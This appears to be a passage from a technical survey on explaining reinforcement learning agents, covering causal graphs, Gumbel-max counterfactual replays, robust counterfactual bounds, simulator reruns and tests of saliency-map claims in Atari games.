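*Distal Explanations* starts from how people explain agents. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. They mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game most often, followed by time, especially what the agent would do later. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day.

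The method combines three components. The hand-drawn graph supplies the path from the action to the reward. A decision tree, trained on the agent's recorded states and actions, approximates the policy. A recurrent neural network takes a sequence of past states and actions and predicts the "distal action", the later action that depends most on the current one.

Suppose the agent builds a depot when it has 4 soldiers and 1 barracks, and the tree checks both numbers before choosing "depot". The program keeps only the variables that are also on the depot's causal path. Soldiers are on that path and barracks are not, so the explanation includes the 4 soldiers and the goal of destroying enemies. This filter is meant to remove irrelevant variables, but it can remove a real reason, because an agent may build a depot when it already has enough barracks, even though depots don't affect barracks.

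To answer "why not?", the program moves a feature just past a threshold in the tree. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks, and the tree's current choice requires more than 2. Changing the number to 1.99 changes the tree's choice to building barracks. This is a minimal-change counterfactual for the tree, but 1.99 barracks is not a possible state of the game. The nearest valid answer would be 2.

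The distal action completes the explanation. If the agent trains soldiers instead of building barracks, the explanation is that it has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers and is training more to enable an attack, which is the distal action. However, the recurrent network learns which actions tend to follow others, and an action that usually comes before another isn't always necessary for it. Training soldiers makes an attack stronger, but an agent that already has ten soldiers can attack without training more.

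The tree predicts actions better than the influence model in all six environments, as expected, since it was trained to predict them. It makes these predictions without the graph, so its accuracy is not evidence that the graph's arrows are correct. The researchers drew all six graphs by hand and acknowledge that this may not be feasible in larger domains.

### Learning the graph from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from data, though someone still has to divide the state into named variables. Every arrow runs from a variable or action at one step to a variable at the next, so its direction is known in advance. To decide whether barracks affect the number of marines (the game's basic soldiers) at the next step, the program tests whether the two are still statistically related when all other current variables and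 the action are held fixed. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule identifies the right arrows if the chosen variables and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next, the next values arise independently of one another, and no coincidence hides a dependence.

Learning a separate graph for each action would divide the data into small parts and would be impossible for continuous actions. The program instead learns one graph and a set of weights that change with the action. The weight of cause i is

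αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ·q)),

where q is a vector computed from the action, kᵢ is a learned vector for that cause, and the sum runs over all the causes of the variable. Suppose a variable has two causes, barracks and money, and kᵢ·q is 2 for barracks and −1 for money. Their weights are then 0.84 and 0.04, and the remaining weight, about 0.11, goes to the action itself. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation omits the arrow from money for this action. Since the network can compute q from any number, the method also works for continuous actions. In LunarLander with adjustable engines, it traced the throttle settings through the craft's velocities to its angle and its distance from the target.

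The program builds a path by running the learned model forward together with the agent's policy, so the path includes what the agent would do next. Yu and colleagues give an example from a StarCraft II task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each new marine. After the agent builds depots, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 within two steps and to 6 within three, and marines rise from 0 to 6 within four. The minimally complete explanation includes only the marines and omits the barracks, which can't be built without a depot.

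But the agent already had seven depots, so it might have produced marines without building more. To find the effect of the new depots, the program can simulate the same steps with a different first action. If doing nothing would have led to five marines, the new depots account for only one. Yu and colleagues define their "why not?" explanations by this kind of comparison.

They tested the learned arrows in an artificial environment with known equations and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0 per cent when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent when using the weights without the independence tests.

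In the marine task, the agent also learned partly from play simulated by the causal model, so the model helped shape the policy it explains. This connects the two more closely than fitting a model after training would, but the policy still doesn't use the model to choose actions.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that arrows labelled with actions reveal little in games with many units. For example, attacking units always affect the enemy's base, because attacking is all they can do. CausalXRL instead draws arrows between strategic quantities, such as the numbers of each type of unit. For each pair, it fits a sum of many small regression trees that predicts the change in one quantity from the other, with everything else held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects have the same sign.

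Experts still choose the variables, and the method assumes they have included every relevant one. To test the models, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's action from the variables identified as its causes. All four test environments had discrete actions. Accuracy ranged from 86.0 per cent in a small strategy game to 91.4 per cent in CartPole. An ordinary decision tree scored 80.3 per cent in the strategy game and 94.1 per cent in CartPole. The test uses a model fitted to the agent's own choices, unlike the rule of Madumal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not as accounts of its internal reasoning.

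*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no graph. The method adds a small random shift to every action while the policy runs, and records the total reward. It then learns a single number Z that summarises the episode's states and actions, such that shifting the actions changes Z and the reward in a consistent way. The weights in Z show which features mattered at which times. Because the shifts are random, they are real interventions, whereas the other methods rely mostly on what the agent happened to do. The method suits continuous actions, which can be shifted by small amounts, but it explains why whole episodes go well or badly, not why the agent took one action. In a pendulum task described in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026), the policy's mean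 reward was −28.0 from one range of starting angles and −30.4 from the mirror-image range, although the physics is the same on both sides.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an experiment in which a model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the model's gradients serve as explanations. These explanations varied 82 per cent less between similar states than random ones did, but random explanations are a very weak baseline.

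| Method | Source of the graph | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | Drawn by hand | No |
| Distal explanations | Drawn by hand | No |
| Causal world model | Learned, for variables a person has chosen | Yes |
| CausalXRL | Learned, for variables a person has chosen | Not tested |
| Causal reduction | No graph, only a learned summary | Yes |

A different approach models how the agent arrived at its policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) builds a causal graph of the computation that solves an MDP and searches it for the causes of an action. This comes closer to explaining why the agent chose the action, but it requires the MDP, which someone with only a trained network may not have.

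### Drawing and checking the graph

If the environment has written rules and about ten variables, someone who knows the rules should draw the graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that stating the direction of each effect is much easier than writing the equations. If the rules are unknown, the program can learn the graph, but only from what the agent has tried. In the marine task, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the money, because the agent had built too few workers for the program to detect the connection.

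A missing arrow like this one removes reasons from the explanations, so an explanation of why the agent built a worker could mention the cost but not the income. An extra arrow adds false reasons. When Yu and colleagues left out the independence tests, the model gave game time a weight of 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots, because the agent always built more depots as the game went on. The resulting explanation was that the agent would have 4 depots because the clock stood at 140. A reversed arrow would make a result look like a purpose, as if the agent trained soldiers in order to get barracks.

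Predictive accuracy won't reveal an unnecessary arrow. Yu and colleagues prove that, with well-trained equations, a graph with more arrows predicts at least as well as one with fewer. If the environment can restart from a saved state, a direct test is to change one variable, keep the others fixed and repeat the same action. For example, if changing the clock from 140 to 400 doesn't affect the number of depots after the action, the arrow from time to depots should be removed. In a random environment, the test needs many runs from both the original and the changed state.

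Linear equations are enough if each cause has roughly the same effect whatever the values of the others. They predicted actions at least as well as neural networks in four of the six environments above, but Madumal and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption. It fails when one resource limits the effect of another. Suppose each barracks can train two soldiers and each depot can support eight. With one depot and two barracks, the agent can have four soldiers, and a second depot adds none. With six barracks, it can have eight, and a second depot adds four. A linear equation gives the depot the same effect in both cases, so an explanation based on it would justify building a depot even when the agent needs barracks. The user can detect this error by comparing predicted and actual changes separately for states with few barracks and states with many.

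## Finding other actions that would have led to a better outcome

When an episode ends badly, a user may want to know which other action would have prevented the result. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) ask whether different decisions by clinicians would have prevented a patient's death in hospital. Answering this requires replaying that patient's stay with different actions while holding chance factors fixed. Tracing a causal chain does not answer a question about one patient, because a chain describes only what an action usually leads to.

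### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Because an MDP gives only the probability of each next state, the analyst rewrites it as an SCM:

Sₜ₊₁ := f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ) and Aₜ := π(Sₜ).

The noise Uₜ represents every chance event at step t. Once the state, action and noise are fixed, f gives exactly one next state. Over random draws of Uₜ, f must produce each next state with the same probability as the MDP. The analyst infers each step's noise by abduction, changes one or more actions and runs f forward.

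Suppose half the patients with an infection would recover with antibiotic A, and the same patients would recover with antibiotic B. If a patient received A and died, B would not have saved them. But a new simulation with B draws new noise, so the patient recovers in half the runs, and a reader might credit B for those recoveries. Keeping the original noise fixed prevents this mistake and keeps the replay identical to the record until the first changed action.

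Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the reward from such replays over all recorded episodes gives the new policy's expected reward. Replays therefore break down the average difference in reward between two policies by episode. Every function f that fits the MDP gives the same average, but two such functions can imply that the new policy would have saved different patients.

### One MDP, several answers

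The recovery rates do not show which patients each antibiotic cures. If A works only on one strain of bacteria and B only on another, and each strain causes half the cases, the rates are the same as before, but now B would have saved the patient who died on A.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, or outcomes. The agent took an action, and outcome 2 occurred.

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the other action |
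|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One valid SCM draws U uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, with length equal to the outcome's probability, and returns the outcome whose interval contains U. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers 0.25 to 0.5 under the action taken. Since outcome 2 was observed, U must lie in that range. Under the other action, outcome 1 has probability 0, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so outcome 3 would have occurred.

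With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, abduction again places U between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, outcome 4 now covers 0.25 to 0.75, so it would have occurred. Both models reproduce every probability in the table, so no experiment can show which is right, just as no data can distinguish the shift and mirror models for a continuous outcome.

Other valid models give different answers. The noise values that lead to outcome 2 under the action taken have a total probability of 0.25, as do those that lead to outcome 3 under the other action. The two sets could overlap completely, partly or not at all, so the counterfactual probability of outcome 3 can be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true of outcomes 2 and 4. The MDP rules out only outcome 1, which is impossible under the other action.

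### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag find it unintuitive that outcome 3 should have followed. The other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it gives no reason for 2 to turn into 3. They propose a condition that excludes such answers, *counterfactual stability*. Let p be the probabilities under the action taken and p′ those under the other action. If outcome i occurred, it could have changed to outcome j only if

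p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

In the example, these ratios are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5 for outcomes 1 to 4. Only outcome 4 has a higher ratio than outcome 2, so only outcome 4 could have replaced it.

With two outcomes, stability implies that a treatment which raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would have survived without it. Epidemiologists already use this condition, and it is enough to determine the answer. With more outcomes, stable models can give different answers. Here the order 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies stability and makes outcome 4 certain, while other stable models keep outcome 2.

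The Gumbel-max SCM is one particular model that always satisfies stability. It gives each outcome j a noisy score,

log pⱼ + gⱼ,

and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Each gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can compute as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. With this noise, every outcome wins exactly as often as its probability requires. A different action changes the log pⱼ terms, while the gⱼ stay as they were.

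Suppose outcome 2 won with a score of 0.5 and outcome 4 scored 0.1. The other action leaves outcome 2's score unchanged and adds log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 to outcome 4's score, so outcome 4 wins with 1.02. If outcome 4 had originally scored −1, outcome 2 would still have won.

To find how often outcome 2 keeps its lead, calculate the probability that it wins under both actions. It must then beat each rival even under the action that favours that rival more. Relative to outcome 2, the rivals' larger weights are:

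- outcome 1: max(0.25/0.25, 0/0.25) = 1
- outcome 3: max(0.30/0.25, 0.25/0.25) = 1.2
- outcome 4: max(0.20/0.25, 0.50/0.25) = 2

With Gumbel noise, the chance of winning is an outcome's own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Outcome 2 therefore wins under both actions with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 1/5.2 ≈ 0.192. Since it wins under the action taken with probability 0.25, the counterfactual probability is

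(1/5.2) / 0.25 = 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77.

The remaining 0.23 goes to outcome 4, because stability excludes outcome 3.

Programs usually estimate such probabilities by sampling. The simplest way is to draw all the gⱼ at random and keep only the draws in which the observed outcome wins, which in this example discards three quarters of them. The winning score follows a standard Gumbel distribution whichever outcome wins, so a faster method draws that score first and assigns it to the observed outcome. It then draws the other scores from Gumbel distributions shifted by log pⱼ and cut off at the winning score. Subtracting log pⱼ from each score recovers the noise, which the program adds to the new log-probabilities to find which outcome wins.

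The method can be added to any MDP with a finite number of states, which partly explains its popularity. But Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max SCM from any other model that fits the same probabilities. The 0.77 therefore depends on the choice of model as much as on the table.

### Finding a flaw in a treatment policy

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simple simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation includes four vital signs and three treatments. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatments have stopped, which gives a reward of 1. A patient dies when at least three signs are abnormal, which gives a reward of −1. A fifth of the patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose level fluctuate more.

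The simulated physicians followed the best policy for the full simulation, except that they took a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. The researchers used data from 1,000 of the physicians' patients to estimate an MDP that deliberately omitted glucose and diabetes, and then computed the best policy for that MDP. Two standard methods for evaluating a policy from decisions made under another policy rated the new policy above the physicians', but it performed worse than theirs in new runs of the full simulation.

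The counterfactual replays were just as optimistic when averaged over all patients, as the theorem about averages predicts, but they showed which patients to look at. In 10 per cent of the recorded cases, the patient had died but was discharged in most replays under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet the patient was discharged in all five replays. The model had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the other three signs are normal.

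The counterfactuals were wrong here, but a reviewer could discover this only from the glucose readings, which were not in the model's data. The method therefore does not show that the policy would have saved these patients, and Oberst and Sontag present it as a way to select cases for expert review.

### The best sequence with at most k changes

Replaying an episode under a new policy may change every action, which makes it hard to see which change mattered. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) instead searches for the best action sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions.

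The method first builds a *counterfactual MDP* for the recorded episode. For each step t, this MDP gives the probability that the process would have moved to state s′ if it had been in state s and the agent had taken action a, given the transition that actually occurred at that step. The method estimates these probabilities with the Gumbel-max SCM. They differ from step to step because each recorded transition gives different information about the noise. Repeating all the recorded actions in this MDP reproduces the recorded episode with certainty.

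The search works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable from state s with r steps left and at most c changes still available. It is the larger of two quantities:

- keep the recorded action a*: R(s, a*) + Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- take the best other action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here R is the reward, P comes from the counterfactual MDP for that step, and the sums run over all next states s′. The value of h is 0 when no steps are left, and only the recorded action is allowed when no changes are left.

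Suppose two steps and one change remain. Keeping the recorded action earns 3 now and an average of 3.2 at the last step. Changing it also earns 3 now, but an average of 3.6 at the last step. The totals are 6.2 and 6.6, so the program makes the change now.

The computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of possible actions, T the number of steps and k the maximum number of actions that can be changed. For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and k = 3, this product is 16,500, while about 1.16 million action sequences differ from the recorded one in at most three actions.

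The result is a policy, because the best later change can depend on how the patient responds to an earlier one. Sampling from this policy gives specific alternative histories. The policy gives the best outcome only on average, so a sampled history can still end worse than the recorded one.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients in a clinical trial, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme of the session, one of 11. The reward was higher for lower severity. At each severity level, the program could choose only themes that a therapist had used at that level.

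According to the model, most patients would have improved only slightly with up to three changes. The gain in total reward exceeded 3 per cent for a fifth of patients. For one patient, the average gain was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes for this patient clustered around three sessions, the first when the depression had begun to worsen again. They mostly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's thoughts, with behavioural activation, which works on their activities. A clinical psychologist who had helped run the trial found this sensible because cognitive restructuring is very hard to use when symptoms are severe.

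Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were nearly optimal in retrospect. But the choices may also look that way because a severity score from 0 to 4 leaves out much of what therapists know about a patient. If they used a theme mainly with patients who were already recovering, it would look effective in the data even if it did nothing. The model cannot correct for this, because it assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of theme and the next score. The psychologist's approval shows that the advice is plausible, but it does not test whether this patient would have recovered faster.

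In artificial data with more randomness, the number of distinct alternative histories grew quickly with k. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore recommend a small k, so that a person can look through the histories.

### Bounds over every compatible causal model

The Gumbel-max SCM gives a single answer to a counterfactual question, even though the MDP is compatible with many. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) compute the full range of possible answers.

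They represent each possible value of the noise as a complete table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. An SCM is then a set of probabilities for these tables. Finding the range means making the counterfactual probability as small and as large as possible while still matching the MDP. Even 3 states and 2 actions give 3⁶ = 729 tables, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. Lally and colleagues prove that the answer nevertheless has a simple formula. If the recorded outcome had probability p and the outcome of interest has probability q under the other action, then without further assumptions the limits are

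lower = max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and upper = min(1, q/p).

These are the smallest and largest possible overlaps between the two sets of noise values, divided by p. In the four-outcome example, p is 0.25, so the bounds for outcomes 2, 3 and 4 are 0 and 1. If both probabilities were 0.9, the range would be only 0.89 to 1. The causal model therefore matters little when the environment is nearly deterministic.

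A probability range of 0 to 1 is useless as an explanation, and wide ranges compound over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add counterfactual stability and a second assumption, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under monotonicity, the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it normally is under the other action, and any outcome that could have occurred but did not must be no more likely than it normally is under that action. In the example, this means the probability of outcome 4 can be at most 0.5. Stability rules out outcome 3, so outcome 2 must have a probability between 0.5 and 1, a range that includes the Gumbel-max answer of 0.77.

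The Gumbel-max SCM does not always satisfy monotonicity. In one small MDP, a process had probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of moving to states 0, 1 and 2, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would normally move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max SCM changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that states 0 and 2 were equally likely and neither occurred, so the observation is no reason to favour state 2. Enforcing monotonicity keeps the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6.

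Both assumptions can be wrong. They imply that a patient who died on antibiotic A would also have died on B, which rules out the possibility that each antibiotic kills a different strain. A doctor who knows about the two strains should reject the assumptions, because the failure of A is then good evidence that B would have worked. Lally and colleagues let users remove either assumption, but this widens the ranges.

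To recommend actions, the program uses the ranges to find the policy with the best worst-case outcome. At each step, it assumes the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and picks the action that does best under them. The table compares this robust policy with one based on the Gumbel-max SCM, over 100 recorded episodes for each environment. Rewards have a different scale in each environment.

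| Environment | Average width of the ranges: both assumptions, none | Worst-case value: robust policy | Worst-case value: Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game, more predictable | 0.08, 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid game, less predictable | 0.55, 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31, 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 0.14, 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18, 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy must win this worst-case comparison because it maximises the quantity being compared. How much the Gumbel-max policy loses is more informative, and in the sepsis simulation it loses a great deal. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes does better on average, as it did for one sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, although neither policy reliably improved on the recorded episode. The robust policy tends to repeat the recorded actions when it cannot guarantee an improvement, so its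 explanation may be that no change was sure to help.

Lally and colleagues infer from the similar widths that the two assumptions are not too restrictive. However, stability works by setting upper limits to 0, and the averages leave out transitions with an upper limit of 0, so the averages may understate the effect of stability.

In another test, Lally and colleagues found that their ranges, averaged over many episodes, contained the true expected reward of a new policy, and that the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. This confirms the calculations but does not support either causal assumption, because any SCM that fits the MDP gives the right average.

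Building the counterfactual MDP was also 4 to 251 times faster with the formulas than with the Gumbel-max SCM, which requires sampling.

### When the probabilities are estimates too

All the methods so far treat the MDP's probabilities as known, but these are usually estimates from a limited number of episodes. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore replaces each probability with a confidence interval. Its counterfactual limits hold for every MDP within the intervals and every SCM that fits one of those MDPs and satisfies the two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90 per cent confidence, the limits are correct with at least 90 per cent confidence.

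Suppose the two actions lead to entirely different sets of states. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the data show only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.15 and 0.25, the upper limit rises to 0.25/0.4 ≈ 0.63.

More data reduces one kind of uncertainty but not the other. The table shows the average limits on a policy's value in the more predictable grid game. The policy's true expected value is 333.

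| Episodes used to estimate the MDP | Lower limit | Upper limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The last 138 points come from not knowing the causal model, and further episodes of the same kind cannot remove them.

Lally and colleagues use these limits to find a *minimal robust intervention*, the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees an average reward above a chosen threshold. The search resembles that of Tsirtsis and colleagues, except that it assumes the least favourable probabilities at every step:

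V(s, t, k) = max over a, min over P: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) · V(s′, t + 1, k′).

Here k is the number of changes still available, and k′ equals k if a is the recorded action and k − 1 otherwise. The program increases the initial k until the worst-case value reaches the threshold. The same idea, applied in reverse to a successful episode, finds the fewest changes that would have spoiled the result.

In one grid-game episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action let most replays avoid the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent reached it. The number of actions to blame therefore depends on which outcome the user compares with, and an explanation should state that outcome.

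Policies that Lally and colleagues derived from 100,000 episodes had nearly the same worst-case value as policies derived from the true probabilities. In Frozen Lake, the values were 34.6 and 34.7, compared with −4.8 for a Gumbel-max policy that also allowed for uncertain probabilities. The Gumbel-max method often underestimated how many actions had to change, so a user might conclude that changing one action would have been enough when, given the data, an improvement is guaranteed only by changing two.

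A hundred thousand episodes is far more than most hospitals could supply, and the therapy study had 73. In their experiments, Lally and colleagues also assumed they knew which transitions are possible, although the method lets a user infer this from data by assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition. The method assumes that there are finitely many states and that no hidden factor influences both actions and outcomes.

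### Rerunning a simulator after a different action

If the environment is a program that can restart from a saved state, the analyst can try another action directly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this for an agent that drives on a simulated motorway. At every state, a program called COViz makes the agent take its second-ranked action and then follow its policy for a few more steps. COViz then reloads the saved state and continues with the agent's preferred action. Viewers see both paths on the same screen, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been. Amitai and colleagues chose seven steps for their user studies because fewer may not reveal a difference, while a larger number gives later decisions more influence on the result.

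To select a few situations from many runs, COViz calculates

|V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the other path)|,

where V is the agent's own estimate of future reward. The display then shows the situations where the agent expects the choice to matter most. An agent that wrongly considers a dangerous position safe may give it a low score, so COViz could leave out exactly the mistake a user needs to see.

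In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) examine a whole episode in a similar way. They first rank recorded episodes by a score that combines how much the choice of action matters with how close the agent is to its goal. From the top-ranked episodes, they choose the one with the best outcome. At each state in that episode, they force the agent to take a different action and then let the policy continue. In Lunar Lander, every alternative earned less reward, which Clifford F and colleagues take as evidence that the agent's path was better. But choosing an episode for its good outcome also favours lucky ones. If chance affects the outcome, reruns will tend to do worse even when the changed action makes no difference.

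If the program reloads the state without restoring its random number generator, another driver may brake in one run and not in the other. Even if it restores the generator, the two runs can give the same random numbers to different cars. For example, if a car leaves the road in only one run and the program stops drawing numbers for it, every other car from then on receives numbers meant for a different one. It is safer to give each car its own sequence of random numbers.

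In a video game, the program then determines what would have happened, because the program is the environment. The problem of the four outcomes also applies to a simulator of real traffic. Two simulators could assign the same probability to every outcome but order the outcomes differently, and so give different replays of the same accident.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulator to extend the search for small changes to continuous actions such as insulin doses. Counting changed actions is no longer useful, since a dose can change by a tiny amount. They measure the distance between two sequences as

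D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to the distance, and raising one from 0.02 to 0.04 adds about 1. Their program trains a new policy to maximise the average of G − λD, where G is the total reward and λ sets the cost of departing from the record. A user can also fix the action in certain states, for example by requiring 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. In one example lasting an hour, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8 and the alternative earned 13.7 with a distance of 1.13.

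In Lunar Lander, Dong and colleagues' method found at least one better alternative for 81 per cent of test episodes with a single level of gravity. Rerunning the original policy without further training did so for 61 per cent. With several levels of gravity, the figures were 82 and 50 per cent. The method does not assume an SCM, but it draws new randomness in every run and counts a success if any one of several attempts beats the recorded outcome. It can therefore find a policy that tends to do better from the same starting point, but it does not show whether the changed doses would have helped on the recorded occasion, given that hour's chance events.

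An analyst can record a language model's noise exactly, because the program that makes the random choices is known. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the sampler as a Gumbel-max SCM and store the state of its random number generator at each token. A user can then replace "blue" with "purple" in an answer about favourite colours and regenerate the rest with the original noise. Reusing only the initial random seed would not work, because the edited text is a longer input and the random numbers would no longer line up with the same tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise in the same way to produce counterfactual student writing. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation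 From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead infer the noise from a finished text, to see how that text would have turned out after a change inside the model. They found that changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated passages. Their results depend on treating the original sampler as a Gumbel-max SCM, since a different sampling method with the same probabilities would imply different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by using the same sampler for both texts, but the common practice of excluding unlikely tokens can break counterfactual stability.

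## Testing explanations of agents against the environment and with people

An explanation of an agent can satisfy readers and still be wrong, so researchers test explanations in two ways. They change the environment to see whether the agent behaves as the explanation implies, and they measure whether people understand the agent better after seeing the explanation.

### Turning heatmaps into predictions

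Researchers can test explanations without human participants by altering the environment. They have used this method to check claims based on saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which pixels influence an agent's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the picture.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had drawn from these maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as the things the agent focuses on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. It was based on the diver being bright on the map when the agent shot at it. It is unclear what observation could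 refute a claim about a misunderstanding. In one of the three tested cases, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it.

Atrey and colleagues make such claims testable by putting them into a fixed form: certain concepts are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks behind it. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at these tunnels. Put into the fixed form, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it steering the ball there. If this is right, moving the tunnel sideways should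 move the bright area of the saliency map with it.

The test also depends on how the experimenter makes the change. Blurring pixels distorts the picture without changing the game, and the network may never have received such pictures in training. Moving an object in the game avoids this problem but can change too much. Teleporting the player next to an enemy, for example, also changes the player's distance from everything else. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They prefer changes that leave the concept in question intact, such as reflecting the whole wall of bricks. They made these changes in Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object and the game's own code draws the screen.

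### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained one agent to play Breakout and another to play Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, and computed three kinds of saliency map for each.

In Breakout, they shifted the wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depends on its position, so a salient tunnel is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually makes them, since the experiment measured the saliency map and not where the ball went.

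In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player, possibly because the game is deterministic and an agent could use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it is. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, in four ways: resetting it to zero at irregular intervals, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. However, the score's salience over time was nearly the same as in normal play. The saliency map correctly showed that the score matters to this agent, but not how much harm a false score would do.

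For object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes three of the four correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists three p-values below 0.001. This discrepancy does not change the conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

The remaining test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the maps made by blurring showed this pattern for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had a significant effect on brightness for only one of the five. They had less data for the other four, so a small effect is possible, but most of the association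 in ordinary play probably has another cause. The object-based maps showed no significant effect for any enemy.

These results do not mean that the agent ignores nearby enemies. To find out whether it avoids them, the experimenter would have to count how often it turns away as an enemy comes closer. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but are not explanations by themselves.

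### A procedure for any explanation of an agent

The same approach works for explanations that do not involve heatmaps, such as the claim that the Pac-Man agent avoids the short route to a pill because of a ghost.

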